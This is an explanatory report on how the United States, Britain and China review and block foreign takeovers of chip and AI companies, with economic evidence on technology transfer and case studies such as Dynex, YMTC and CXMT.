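# Consequences of governments blocking foreign takeovers of AI and chip companies

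## How governments review and block foreign takeovers

Investment screening is a government's review, on national security grounds, of foreign purchases of domestic companies or stakes in them. The United States has had a screening committee since 1975. Britain's current law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act), took effect in January 2022, a year after China's current security review rules. All three governments can approve a deal, approve it with conditions or stop it. Many of the best-known disputes of recent years have been about chips and, lately, AI. A deal counts as blocked when a government prohibits it or orders the parties to undo it, or when the parties give up because the government refuses approval or never gives it.

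### What a takeover hands over

A company that wants another firm's technology can buy the product and take it apart, license the technology, or hire away some engineers. Buying the whole firm gives it everything at once. The buyer of a chip design firm gets the patents and the unpublished material that often matters more, such as design files, test results, and notes on what failed. It also becomes the employer of the people who know how to use all this. It gets the customer list, any data the customers have supplied, and, if the firm has a factory, the equipment and process recipes. It also decides which products to develop, where to make them, and who may license the designs.

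Governments' objections follow fairly closely from that list. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign takeovers of American companies, and its annual report for 2025 describes the risks it looks for. It covers companies that make chip-manufacturing equipment, or that design or fabricate chips, because so many military and security systems depend on chips. It also covers companies that have sensitive data about Americans, work in fields with few alternative suppliers, or have technology that could pass through the buyer to a third party.

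Some of these worries are about leaks and others are about supply. Even a buyer that learns nothing new from its purchase can close the plant or stop selling to the army.

China's objections appear similar. In April 2026 China ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company with Chinese founders, but did not disclose its reasons. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Kenneth Zhou (2026) thinks the authorities were concerned that the deal would take algorithms, China-linked data and skilled engineers out of the country together.

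### One deal through CFIUS

When a foreign chipmaker signs a contract to buy an American company that designs processors, the two companies have to decide whether to notify CFIUS, a committee of government departments that the Treasury chairs. Its members include the Departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. The committee may consider only national security.

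Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most deals, but companies file largely because clearance gives them a "safe harbor". Neither the committee nor the president will then reopen the case unless the parties misled the reviewers or broke the terms. If a deal isn't filed, CFIUS can start a review on its own, even after the sale has closed. In 2025 its staff found thousands of unreported deals that might have been under its authority. They looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

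The processor company, though, may well have to file. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018 (FIRRMA) introduced mandatory filings for certain deals, including some that involve "critical technologies", which the regulations define using American export control lists. FIRRMA also extended the committee's authority beyond takeovers to certain minority stakes, including venture capital investments, in companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Economists have since tried to measure how this affected startups.

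The parties can begin with a short form called a declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days. CFIUS assessed 140 declarations in 2025. It cleared 92, asked for a full notice in 36 cases, and told the parties in 11 cases that it could not reach a conclusion on the short form alone. The filers withdrew the remaining one.

A full notice starts a 45-day review. If the committee needs longer, it opens an investigation, which can take another 45 days, plus one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. Deals that involve critical infrastructure or a buyer controlled by a foreign government go to investigation by default. Of the 207 notices filed in 2025, 114 went to investigation. Even so, the committee cleared 67 percent of distinct transactions either on the declaration or in the first 45 days, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Releases CFIUS Annual Report for 2025*.

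Now suppose that the reviewers do find a risk in the sale of the processor company. They then ask whether conditions, which practitioners call mitigation, would remove it. The conditions that CFIUS set in 2025 included:

- limits on sharing intellectual property, trade secrets or technical information with the buyer
- separate computer networks, and access to certain technology for authorised people only
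- a rule that certain facilities and operations stay in the United States
- guaranteed supply to the US government for a fixed period
- a security officer or board member whom the government has approved

Terms like these can defeat much of the purpose of the purchase. The foreign chipmaker might end up owning a design company whose designs it is not allowed to see. Some buyers accept this, perhaps because they mainly want the profits or the American customers. CFIUS cleared 15 notices with mitigation agreements in 2025, and at the end of the year it was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions from 2025 and earlier years.

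Negotiations over terms often take longer than the review period allows, so the companies ask permission to withdraw the notice and file it again to get more time. Most withdrawals happen for this reason. In 2025, companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. They dropped the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven after either CFIUS told them that no conditions would resolve the security risk or they rejected the conditions it proposed.

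If the companies refuse to abandon the deal, the committee can send the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. Only the president can prohibit the deal or order the companies to undo a completed sale. One full review is supposed to take at most 120 days, but a refiling or a government shutdown can extend it considerably. Lapses in federal funding paused the deadlines in some 2025 cases for more than 120 days in total.

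Reviews very rarely end in a presidential decision. Between 2016 and 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices and presidents issued nine decisions, two of them on cases from 2025.

### How the British system differs

The NSI Act relies much less on voluntary notification. A buyer must notify the government of certain acquisitions in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, and completing one without approval is an offence. Chip companies currently fall mostly under "advanced materials", though the government plans to give semiconductors their own sector. Outside the 17 sectors, a buyer can notify voluntarily, and the government can "call in" a deal for detailed review even if nobody has notified it. A single minister in the Cabinet Office decides, so there is no equivalent of the referral to the president.

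The Act also covers British buyers. According to *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26*, the law firm Clifford Chance's digest of the official statistics, acquirers with British links accounted for 72 percent of accepted notifications in the year to March 2026, and for five of the nine cases in which the government imposed terms or a ban. Unlike the American figures, the British ones therefore include more than foreign takeovers.

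Once the government accepts a notification, it has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. After a call-in it has another 30 working days, which it can extend by 45, and the clock stops while it waits for information it has requested. Clifford Chance puts the median time from receiving a notification to imposing a final order at 122 working days including pauses, or roughly half a year, which is a long time for a company short of cash.

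A final order is a legally binding document that attaches conditions to an acquisition, prohibits it or unwinds it. The term can confuse readers, because a headline about a "final order" usually describes a deal that went ahead. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) reports that in 2025-26 buyers submitted 1,324 notifications and the government called in 60 deals, including six that nobody had notified. The government issued nine final orders, of which eight let the acquisition proceed on conditions and one prohibited it. The parties withdrew in four cases. The government cleared most of the rest without conditions, and some were still under review when the year ended.

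The number of orders varies widely from year to year. A&O Shearman's *Business as usual* lists 15 in 2022-23, then five, 17 and nine in the next three years. These numbers are too small to show that the latest fall reflects a change of policy, though the government's wish to attract investment may have contributed. Typical conditions include keeping a capability in the UK, corporate governance rules and data controls. Enforcement has been light so far. In 2025-26 the government identified 42 possible failures to notify and fined nobody.

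### China's two routes

In China, a foreign takeover can face objections under competition law or security law. Different agencies run the two procedures, which apply to different deals.

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) reviews mergers on competition grounds. It can review a purchase even when neither company is Chinese, because the test is based on sales. According to the China guide by King & Wood lawyers in Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the parties must notify SAMR if their combined worldwide sales exceed 12 billion yuan (about $1.7 billion) and at least two of them each sell more than 800 million yuan (about $112 million) a year in China. An alternative test uses combined sales within China. Large chip companies tend to sell a great deal there, so an American purchase of a European or Israeli chipmaker can easily need Chinese approval. SAMR can also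 call in deals below the thresholds. The parties may not close until SAMR has cleared the deal.

SAMR's formal review has three phases of up to 30, 90 and 60 days. Those 180 days begin only when SAMR accepts the filing as complete, which normally takes one to two months but has no legal time limit. SAMR can also pause the review if the parties do not supply requested material on time. Merger agreements usually set a date after which either side may leave, so a deal can end without a decision from SAMR if approval has not come by then.

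Qualcomm, the American phone-chip company, agreed in 2016 to buy the Dutch chipmaker NXP for $44 billion. American and European competition authorities had cleared the purchase by January 2018, but it was scrapped that July when the contract deadline passed without word from China, according to Caixin Global's *Qualcomm’s NXP Purchase Scrapped After Deadline Passes* (2018). SAMR, China's market regulator, said afterwards that Qualcomm's latest proposals had not solved the competition problems and that it was open to more talks. The Express Tribune reported that by SAMR's own calendar the review ran until 15 August and could continue until 14 October. In 2023 Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli manufacturer, after Chinese regulators had not approved it by the deadline, the Associated Press (2023) reported.

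China's commerce ministry said that the Qualcomm delay was an antitrust matter, while many observers blamed the trade war with Washington. The King & Wood lawyers think both may have played a part, citing the delay's overlap with the trade war and Chinese companies' persistent complaints about Qualcomm's patent licensing. They also say that SAMR's reviews can extend to national security and industrial policy. When a regulator lets the time run out, it publishes no reasoned decision, so outsiders have to guess how much each factor mattered.

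The other route is a security review much closer to the American and British ones. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, houses the review office and leads the work jointly with the commerce ministry. Under the NDRC's *Measures for Security Review of Foreign Investments* (2020), a foreign investor must declare its plans before investing in defence or taking control of a company in a long list of "important" fields that bear on national security. The list includes information technology, internet services and "key technologies". Control means half the equity or more, but a smaller stake is enough if it brings major influence over the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology.

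The office has 15 working days to decide whether a review is necessary. An ordinary review takes up to 30 working days. If doubts remain, a special review takes up to 60 more, and the office can extend that in special circumstances. It can then clear the investment, clear it on conditions or prohibit it. If the investor has already completed a prohibited deal, the office sets a deadline for selling the shares or assets and restoring the earlier position. The rules also cover indirect investment, so they can apply to Chinese startups that move their headquarters abroad. Manus had moved to Singapore before Meta bought it, but China still blocked the deal.

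### Four ways a deal can end

Leaving aside plain clearance, a review can end in four ways, and they leave the technology in quite different places.

*Prohibition* before closing is the cleanest way to block a takeover. The target keeps its owner, and the buyer has learned only what the target disclosed during negotiations, though that may not be trivial.

*Forced divestment* happens after a takeover closes. The government can make the buyer sell the shares and return the files, but it can't undo what engineers learned while the companies were combined. This matters more the more time passes between closing and the order. Partly for this reason, CFIUS can impose temporary restrictions while it reviews a deal, as it did for two notices in 2025. Both presidential orders that year required the buyer to divest an American business.

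*Abandonment* means that the parties drop the deal, either because the government has told them what it plans to do or because time has run out. The result for the technology is much the same as under a prohibition.

Under *approval with conditions*, a government allows the change of ownership but tries to keep the technology or the supply where it is. How well this works depends on whether the government keeps checking compliance for years afterwards.

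The latest official figures, side by side:

| | CFIUS, 2025 | NSI Act, April 2025 to March 2026 | SAMR, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings | 347 (207 notices, 140 declarations) | 1,324 | 706 |
| Approved with conditions | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Prohibited or ordered undone | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Withdrawn | 61 notices: 51 refiled, 7 dropped over security, 3 dropped for commercial reasons | 4 | 13 |

The columns don't measure quite the same thing. CFIUS counts a refiled notice twice, and SAMR's cases are competition reviews, most of them between Chinese companies. SAMR's only prohibition in 2025 concerned one Chinese drug company's purchase of another, while all five of its conditional approvals were for deals between foreign companies. The table has no column for the NDRC, whose rules require it to inform the parties in writing but not to publish decisions or totals.

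A presidential prohibition is not always permanent. In 2025, after a new review, CFIUS adopted a mitigation agreement for a deal that the president had prohibited earlier that year.

### Why most blocks leave no order behind

In 2025, seven deals collapsed over security concerns at CFIUS, while the president issued two decisions. This is unsurprising given buyers' incentives. With few exceptions, the law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential, even the fact that a company has filed, but presidential decisions are public. A buyer told that no conditions would resolve the concerns can therefore withdraw quietly or have the president name it as a threat to national security. Most prefer to withdraw, which stops the deal without the government having to defend an order.

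Cases in the UK can also go unreported. The government must publish a notice when it makes a final order, but the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains that nothing in the Act obliges it to publish information about an individual acquisition before then. If the buyer withdraws after a call-in, the public may never learn of the case unless one of the companies has shareholders to inform.

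Outsiders therefore hear about ambitious deals between listed companies, but not about a venture fund that quietly drops a small stake in a startup. There must also be bids that nobody makes because a lawyer has advised that they would fail, and no agency can count them.

CFIUS recorded 536 withdrawals during investigations over the ten years to 2025. Most withdrawn notices are refiled, at least judging by 2025, so these withdrawals should not all be counted as hidden blocks. The "commercial reasons" category is also ambiguous, because it might well include buyers that lost their financing when the review dragged on.

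### What would have happened otherwise

Measuring the effect of a block requires knowing what would have happened if the deal had gone through, which nobody can observe. Comparing blocked deals with allowed ones can mislead because governments don't choose which deals to block at random. In Britain, for example, Dechert's figures show that investors with links to China made up 2 percent of notifications in 2025-26 but 30 percent of the deals called in for review.

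After the call-in, the difference between China-linked and other buyers mostly disappears. According to Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026), China-linked buyers were involved in 32 percent of the called-in deals that the government cleared without conditions, and in three of the nine final orders. The numbers are small and cover only one year, but the government seems to separate the two groups when it decides which deals to call in. The companies in blocked deals are unusual because they own something that a government considers sensitive, and their buyer often comes from a rival country. Some were for sale because they were running out of money, and a company like that may shrink after a block for unrelated reasons.

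The effects of tighter screening are also hard to isolate because other policies changed in the same years. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China, and from January 2025 it restricted some American investment in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies. China tightened its own controls on exports of technology and data, as Zhou notes, and several governments began to subsidise domestic chip factories on a large scale. If a Chinese chipmaker lost a deal to buy an American company in 2017 and had fallen behind by 2023, the lost deal is one of several possible explanations.

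A company's success after a failed takeover also doesn't necessarily mean that the failure helped it. Arm, the British chip designer that Nvidia gave up trying to buy in 2022, has since grown during a boom in AI spending that might have helped it under Nvidia's ownership too.

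## What a buyer's country gains from owning a foreign technology firm

Blocking a takeover can slow the spread of a technology only if ownership would have given the buyer knowledge that it could not have got otherwise, or not as soon. Economists have mostly tried to measure this extra learning by counting patents.

### A model of investors who learn

*Fencing Off Silicon Valley*, by Akcigit, Ates and colleagues, models how such learning might happen and how a government should respond. The model covers corporate venture capital, in which an established company buys a stake in a startup, but not full takeovers. Takeovers give the buyer far more access, so the results apply to them only loosely.

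The model has two countries, each with one established firm in every industry. The more productive firm has the larger market share. The productivity gap between the two firms is a whole number of steps, each of which multiplies productivity by the same factor. Akcigit and colleagues fitted the model to American data and estimated that each step raises productivity by about 5.6 percent, so a firm four steps ahead is about 24 percent more productive than its rival.

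New business ideas arrive at random. An entrepreneur in the leading country with an idea that would beat the leading local firm needs outside money to start a company. If domestic investors don't provide it, the lagging foreign firm can fund the startup. If that firm also declines, nobody develops the idea.

Backing a startup both hurts and helps the foreign firm. The startup replaces the old leader and is one step better, so the foreign firm falls another step behind. But the foreign firm gets a share of the startup's profits and learns from it faster than it would from a company in which it had no stake. This learning happens at random times, and each time the foreign firm either reaches the leader's level or moves up a single step.

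Take some invented numbers. The backer is four steps behind once the startup is running, and each episode has a 25 percent chance of bringing full catch-up. The average episode then closes

0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 steps.

With the same odds and a gap of ten steps, the average would be 3.25. This helps explain why, in the model, firms far behind the leader are the most eager to invest, while firms that have almost caught up don't invest at all.

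In the model, the cost of investing abroad varies by opportunity and is equally likely to take any value between zero and an upper limit. The foreign firm invests if the cost is less than the amount the stake would add to its own value. Government screening raises the upper limit.

A second invented example shows the effect. Domestic investors fund 70 percent of ideas, the cutoff is 2, and costs range from 0 to 4. Half of the possible costs are below the cutoff, so foreign firms fund half of the remaining ideas, or 15 percent of the total, and the other 15 percent die. Now the government makes foreign investment harder, and costs range from 0 to 8. Only a quarter of them are below 2. Foreign firms fund 7.5 percent of ideas, and 22.5 percent die. (This holds the cutoff at 2. In the full model it would shift, because tighter rules also change what later chances to invest are worth.)

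In this example, every idea that loses its foreign backer is abandoned. This follows from the assumption that domestic investors turned the idea down before a foreigner saw it, so they never step in afterwards. Studies of what real startups lost because of screening can test this assumption.

Kateeva, an American startup, resembles the model's entrepreneur quite closely. Scientists trained at MIT founded it in 2008, and it developed printers that lay down the materials for the OLED screens in expensive phones and televisions. According to Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025), *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?*, American venture funds paid for its early years but lost interest because it needed so much capital to scale up. In 2016 Chinese investors, including the display makers BOE and TCL, led an $88 million funding round. CFIUS had no authority at the time over stakes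 that fell short of control. A debt deal in 2019 gave the Chinese investors more control, the founders and senior engineers began to leave, and manufacturing and intellectual property appeared to move to China. Kateeva largely disappeared from the American industry. This was worse for the United States than any outcome in the model, where the startup stays at home and becomes the national leader.

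### Patents after a foreign investment

To test whether investors' countries learn, Akcigit and colleagues collected data on the investments that 344 companies from 32 foreign countries made in American startups between 1976 and 2015. The companies backed 3,560 startups, about half of which obtained at least one patent. Each American patent belongs to a technology class, so the economists could track a country's own patenting in a class before and after one of its companies first backed a startup in that class. They compared this with the country's patenting in another class, where it had patented at a similar rate but its companies had never backed a startup.

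After the first investment, the country's patenting in the class rose by about 17 percent relative to the comparison class, and its citations of patents in the class rose by about 31 percent. The two classes had followed similar trends for the previous five years, and the patenting gap lasted through all five years after the investment. Both increases were much larger in classes that draw heavily on academic research (for patents, 23 percent against 11), which fits the idea that a stake helps most where outsiders find a technology hard to follow. The investing companies' chance of citing the startups they had backed also rose, from roughly 4 percent a year to nearly 8 percent, though this result has no comparison group.

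Akcigit and colleagues call these results correlations. A breakthrough in some field might lead a country's companies both to file more patents and to buy into American startups. To check this, they compared the same technology class in two countries, one that had invested and one that hadn't, and got similar results. This comparison accounts fairly well for a breakthrough that everyone can see, but not for a change specific to one country and one field. If a government launches a programme to build a display industry, for example, its companies' display patents and their investments in American display startups could both rise from that year, even if the companies learn nothing from the investments.

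Most of the investors also came from countries that do not worry American officials. Japan supplied 24 percent of the capital, followed by Germany, Switzerland, Britain, France and Singapore. China ranks second, with 10.7 percent, only if the count extends to 2017.

Akcigit and colleagues then put numbers into the model. They assumed that learning happens about every two years without an investment, a figure they chose from within the range of published estimates. Based on the patent results, they assumed that a stake speeds up learning by 10 percent, which shortens the interval to about 1.8 years. So a government that blocks a stake prevents only a small part of the learning, at least for investments of this kind.

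Finally, the economists asked how hard the United States should make foreign investment. Foreign stakes raise growth by funding ideas that would otherwise go undeveloped, but they also carry a security cost, which in the model rises with the square of the number of foreign investors. Nobody knows how big this cost is, so the economists used what the United States spent on developing and deploying nuclear weapons over five decades, about 1.6 percent of GDP, as a stand-in. With that figure, the best policy is to cut the barriers to foreign investors by 52 percent. With 2.3 percent, which also includes costs such as maintenance, the best policy is to raise the barriers.

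Akcigit and colleagues regard 2.3 percent as very high and conclude that, for most estimates, the United States should attract more foreign investment. But they also cite estimates that trade secret theft costs the American economy 1 to 3 percent of GDP, and their advice reverses within that range. Readers can therefore find support for either barriers or openness in the model, depending on how worried they already are about security. The model also has only one foreign country, so it can't treat a Swiss investor differently from a Chinese one, as screening agencies do.

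### Patents after a Chinese takeover

*China's Global Ownership* (Bai, Laeven and colleagues, 2026) covers cases closer to those that governments block. It traces the owners of 161,773 very large companies in 159 countries from 2012 to 2021, following chains of holding companies through tax havens to the ultimate owner. It then compares companies before and after they gained a Chinese owner with similar companies that never had one.

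Under Chinese ownership, acquired companies spent about 7 percent more on research and development and increased their capital stock by about the same percentage, according to *China's Global Corporate Takeovers Turn Foreign R&D into Chinese Patents*, a study summary from the research centre SCCEI. But they patented no more than before, and their return on assets fell by about one percentage point, a large drop given an average of around 4 percent. The new patents appeared at the parent company in China. After a Chinese company's first takeover in a developed economy, its own patents rose from about 21 to 64 a year. For state-owned buyers, they rose from 15 to 83. First takeovers outside developed economies brought no such increase.

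In *An Event Study of Home and Host Country Patent Generation*, Anderson, Sutherland and Severe studied Chinese purchases of innovative companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. After the purchases, the buyers' patent applications in China rose significantly, while those of the acquired companies changed little. The researchers attribute this to Chinese buyers' tendency to leave the acquired company's management alone, so its research continues as before, while the buyer uses the technology to make products for the Chinese market, where it has distribution channels and official contacts that foreign companies lack. This would also explain why a company sells good technology to a competitor, since the technology may be worth more to the competitor.

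The jump from 21 to 64 is a raw average, though, and the size of the effect depends heavily on how the economists measure it. A draft by Bai, Ke and colleagues (2025) used a different count, and conference slides by Bai, Ke and colleagues (2026) include a regression in the appendix:

| Chinese parent's patents around the takeover | All buyers | State-owned buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average, total for the following three years (2025 draft) | 139 to 236 | 94 to 265 |
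| Raw average per year (2026 version) | 21 to 64 | 15 to 83 |
| Regression, following three years (2026 slides) | up 9% | up 17.8% |

A regression of this kind normally accounts for lasting differences between companies and for the general growth of patenting over the period, which a raw average can't do. If the estimate falls from a tripling to 9 percent, most of the jump probably has little to do with the takeover. Bai and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as preliminary.

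In *Discussion of China's Global Ownership* (2026), a review given at the same conference, the economist Vidhan Goyal offers a likely reason for the jump in patents. Chinese companies that buy in developed countries were patenting much more than other buyers before the purchase. A company that is expanding quickly may file more patents and buy a foreign company in the same year without either causing the other. The timing fits this explanation, because SCCEI dates the jump to the year of the takeover, and research usually takes longer than that to produce a patent.

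Goyal also objects to the definition of ownership. A 10 percent stake can be enough for a company to count as Chinese-owned, and the mining company Rio Tinto counts as Chinese-controlled because of a 14 percent indirect stake linked to the state company Chinalco. Some of the "takeovers" are therefore closer to large minority holdings.

Bai and colleagues tried to establish cause and effect using Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that Beijing launched in 2015. The plan encouraged Chinese companies, especially state-owned ones, to buy foreign companies in ten high-tech fields. Research spending by foreign companies in those fields rose after 2015. But Goyal points out that the share of companies with Chinese owners rose by only 0.3 percentage points. If Chinese ownership had caused the whole increase in spending, its effect on each acquired company would have to be implausibly large.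 Something else, perhaps growing worldwide competition in these technologies, must explain much of the increase. The test also covers only the foreign companies, so it can't show where the Chinese parent companies' patents came from.

In the host country, local rivals spent roughly 0.27 percent less on research for each additional percentage point of an industry's assets that Chinese owners held. The industry's total research spending barely changed, because the Chinese-owned companies spent more. American owners did not increase research spending or patents at the companies they bought, and did not reduce those companies' profits. Japanese owners showed a milder version of the Chinese pattern.

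This evidence covers very large companies in every industry, including mining and hotels. The data would not include a startup or a small chipmaker.

### What a patent count misses

Ordinary patent counts give some indication of where inventive work happens, but they can mislead after a takeover because the new owner can decide which company in the group files. If engineers at a foreign subsidiary invent something and the parent files the patent in China, China's count rises although the engineers haven't moved. The parent does then control who may use the invention, which is a different kind of gain.

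Patent counts can also understate what the buyer's country gains. Patent offices publish the patents they grant, so chipmakers keep their process recipes secret rather than patent them. A buyer could learn all of these recipes without filing any patents.

Citations are even weaker evidence. An investor that has studied a startup closely will naturally cite it more, which shows that the investor knows the startup's work but not that its own engineers could reproduce it. Governments that block chip deals want to know what the buyer's country will be able to make, so it's more useful to look at what one buyer did with one factory.

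### Dynex, a takeover that went ahead

Dynex Semiconductor makes high-power chips in Lincoln, England, including the insulated-gate bipolar transistor (IGBT), a switch that controls the heavy currents in trains, electric cars and power grids. In 2008 Zhuzhou CSR Times Electric bought 75 percent of the company. The buyer belonged to a state-owned Chinese rail group, now CRRC, which makes high-speed trains.

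The group had been importing most of its IGBTs from Europe and Japan, where competing train makers such as Siemens and Alstom were also based. Dynex's chief executive, Paul Taylor, told the state newspaper China Daily that the group wanted its own technology so that it would depend less on these imports (Liu, 2013, *A fitting acquisition*).

Taylor said openly that Chinese engineers seconded to Lincoln played an important part in transferring technology to the parent company. Dynex also helped set up an IGBT production line in Zhuzhou, including installing the equipment and designing the assembly process. It regularly sent experts to make sure that the new line resembled the one in Lincoln. The two companies shared the intellectual property in newly developed chips. The Zhuzhou plant cost 1.4 billion yuan (about $225 million) and was expected to produce chips worth 2 billion yuan a year.

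The Chinese plant was also a generation ahead of the British one. Chipmakers print chips on discs of silicon called wafers, and larger wafers hold more chips. Dynex had moved from 4-inch to 6-inch wafers for its IGBTs in Lincoln, while the Zhuzhou line used 8-inch wafers, which have nearly 80 percent more area than 6-inch ones. In EEPower's *8 inch IGBT wafer and module production opens in China*, Taylor said that Dynex had "extended our technology to support the design of this new facility". In China Daily's *Train maker gains high-end technology*, Liu (2015) credited the purchase with giving the rail group both IGBT technology and the ability to develop it further.

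Lincoln doesn't seem to have lost what Zhuzhou gained. Dynex had fewer than 250 employees in 2008 and around 300 five years later. Its research team grew from 12 people to about 40, including the Chinese engineers on secondment. Power Systems Design's *Opening of £1.8m R&D centre* (2012) describes a new research building as part of an £11.25 million investment. Taylor said Dynex could not have afforded the upgrades on its own. The parent also became Dynex's biggest customer, accounting for about a third of sales.

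He, Khan and Shenkar (2018), in *Subsidiary capability upgrading under emerging market acquirers*, interviewed senior managers and engineers at the British company Dynex and its Chinese owner, and followed the relationship from 2008 to 2015. They concluded that Dynex had improved its products and production methods and moved into new kinds of work, and that each company had learned from the other. In *Investment review powers seen backfiring on UK* (Wang, 2020), He gave the example of the Chinese company teaching Dynex to design and make power electronics for railways.

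Most of these witnesses had reasons to describe the takeover favorably, so they may have somewhat overstated the benefits to Lincoln. Taylor worked for the buyer, and the academics got their access partly through one author's long relationship with it. The transfer to Zhuzhou is harder to doubt, because Taylor described it in detail to the Chinese newspaper and the trade press.

The buyer decided where the business would grow. Zhuzhou took the low-voltage chips, which customers need in large quantities, and Lincoln specialised in the high-voltage ones. Taylor recalled being told that Dynex should grow, but that "the rapid growth is something that should happen in China". Dynex still makes chips in Britain and can send large orders to factories in China. The parent later set up a research centre in Britain, with plans for hundreds of engineers. According to PowerPulse's *Dynex announces UK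 based power semi innovation centre*, Dynex may use the centre's relevant chip results without paying royalties, which suggests that the parent owns the rights to them.

UKTN's *UK government gives £3m to Chinese-owned microchip firm based in Lincoln* (2023) reports that British public bodies, mostly the national innovation agency, gave Dynex £3 million towards its research over a decade. In October 2022 the Pentagon put CRRC on its list of "Chinese military companies".

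City AM's *UK government gives millions to China-backed semiconductor firm in Lincoln* adds that in 2021 members of parliament's defence committee, relying on a 2018 newspaper story, warned that CRRC could have used what it learned to develop railguns, which fire projectiles by electromagnetic force, for the Chinese navy. There is no public evidence in these accounts that it did. Heavy-current switches do have military uses, but by then a forced sale of Dynex would have achieved little, because the line in Zhuzhou was running and the engineers who knew how to run it were in China.

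Dynex is a favourable case for the view that takeovers transfer capability. It had a working factory for the buyer to copy, unlike Imagination Technologies, a British designer of graphics chips that also came under Chinese ownership. The buyer had money, its own engineers and a huge home market for IGBTs. With those advantages it might have learned to make them without Dynex, by hiring specialists or finding another partner, though probably later. If Britain had blocked the sale in 2008, the Zhuzhou line might have been delayed by some years, but Dynex would have needed another investor to pay for the upgrades in Lincoln.

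## Chinese bids for American and German chip companies

China had not yet made chips a national priority when Dynex was sold in 2008. In 2014 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world across the chip supply chain by 2030, supported by $100 billion to $150 billion of public and private money. Chinese companies and funds then tried to buy foreign chip firms, and often succeeded. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) cites an estimate that they had completed more than $11 billion of foreign chip takeovers by late 2017. One was the $1.8 billion purchase of OmniVision, which designs camera chips.

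The bids that the United States stopped or scared off are therefore a minority, and the best-documented ones involve quite different technologies. They range in value from a $23 billion offer for Micron in 2015 to a $2.9 million purchase that President Trump ordered undone in January 2026.

### Micron, and what China built instead

In July 2015 Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed Chinese investment firm, offered $23 billion for Micron, an Idaho company that makes the two main kinds of memory chip. DRAM holds the data a computer is working on and loses it when the power goes off, while NAND flash keeps files without power.

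Tsinghua Unigroup's offer for Micron was informal, and the two sides never signed anything. Micron replied that CFIUS would block the sale, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the South China Morning Post's *Micron believes deal with China’s Tsinghua not possible*. Lincoln Daily News reported that Senators John McCain and Charles Schumer objected publicly, with Schumer arguing that Micron's chips go into American weapons, and that Unigroup's chairman then visited to try again. The visit produced no deal for CFIUS to review, so there is no official finding, only the senators' objections and Micron's own prediction of what the committee would do.

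Unigroup then joined with XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan, to form Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory. Semiconductor Digest's *Insights From Leading Edge* (2017) reported a view that YMTC would probably need manufacturing technology from an established producer. It also cited the research firm Gartner's estimate that XMC had only a 40 percent chance of being able to produce 100,000 wafers by 2020.

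YMTC had plenty of money and some foreign help. *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?*, a report by the Washington think tank ITIF, puts the initial government funding for YMTC's first Wuhan factory at $24 billion, slightly more than Unigroup had offered for all of Micron. XMC had developed its first 3D flash, which stacks memory cells in layers, jointly with the American company Spansion, according to the market research firm DRAMeXchange.

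The later progress came more from YMTC's own research. Its engineers put the memory cells on one wafer and the circuits that control them on another, then bond the two together, so each wafer can be made with the process that suits it best. By 2022 the company was selling a chip with 232 layers. TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to see how they work, said this was the first chip with more than 200 layers that the firm had found on the market. Its analyst admitted that an earlier prediction about YMTC had been completely wrong.

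In December 2022 the United States put YMTC on its Entity List, so American suppliers need a licence to sell to it. The company laid off a tenth of its staff and cut its expansion plans, and ITIF concluded in 2024 that China's memory makers had fallen behind. They have since recovered. In the second quarter of 2026 YMTC shipped 14 percent of the world's flash memory, measured by storage capacity, and ranked third after Samsung and SK Hynix, according to China Economic Review's *China’s YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers* (2026). Kwon (2026), in the Korean article *YMTC speeds up its pursuit of Samsung and SK with a listing*, gives 16.5 percent for that quarter, citing the same research firm as China Economic Review. YMTC ranked only fifth by revenue because it sells relatively few of the expensive drives that data centres use.

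Flash was a good choice for a company short of foreign tools. Flash makers compete largely on how many layers they can stack and bond, which doesn't require the most advanced lithography machines, the ones that print the finest patterns (it-daily, *Ambitious growth plans ahead of IPO*).

China's DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), had a harder problem and solved it differently. When the chip designer Zhu Yiming and the city government of Hefei launched it in 2016, three companies dominated the DRAM business and held four decades of patents between them. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) traces what happened next.

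Qimonda, a German DRAM maker, went bankrupt in 2009. In June 2015, a month before the Micron offer, a subsidiary of a Canadian patent firm bought about 7,000 Qimonda patents and applications for roughly €30 million. The subsidiary licensed many of them to CXMT in 2019. CXMT's leaders have also said they obtained about 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. The most valuable item was a memory cell design that buries part of the wiring in a trench, which makes the cell smaller and reduces leakage. All three leading producers now use the same basic architecture.

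Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its predecessors, joined CXMT as a consultant and could tell its engineers which of the German design choices to keep. CXMT also hired an executive who had worked at Micron, SanDisk and Applied Materials. It recruited heavily in South Korea and Taiwan, and South Korean prosecutors have charged former Samsung employees with leaking technology to it.

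Hefei's state investment vehicles paid for 80 percent of CXMT's first phase, 14.4 billion yuan out of 18 billion, and kept investing through nearly a decade of losses. Even after its first profitable year, 2025, the company had an accumulated deficit of about 36.65 billion yuan (roughly $5 billion).

CXMT's engineers shrank Qimonda's 46-nanometre chip designs to around 10 nanometres through their own research. Wang and colleagues think these engineers now matter more than the patents, which expire.

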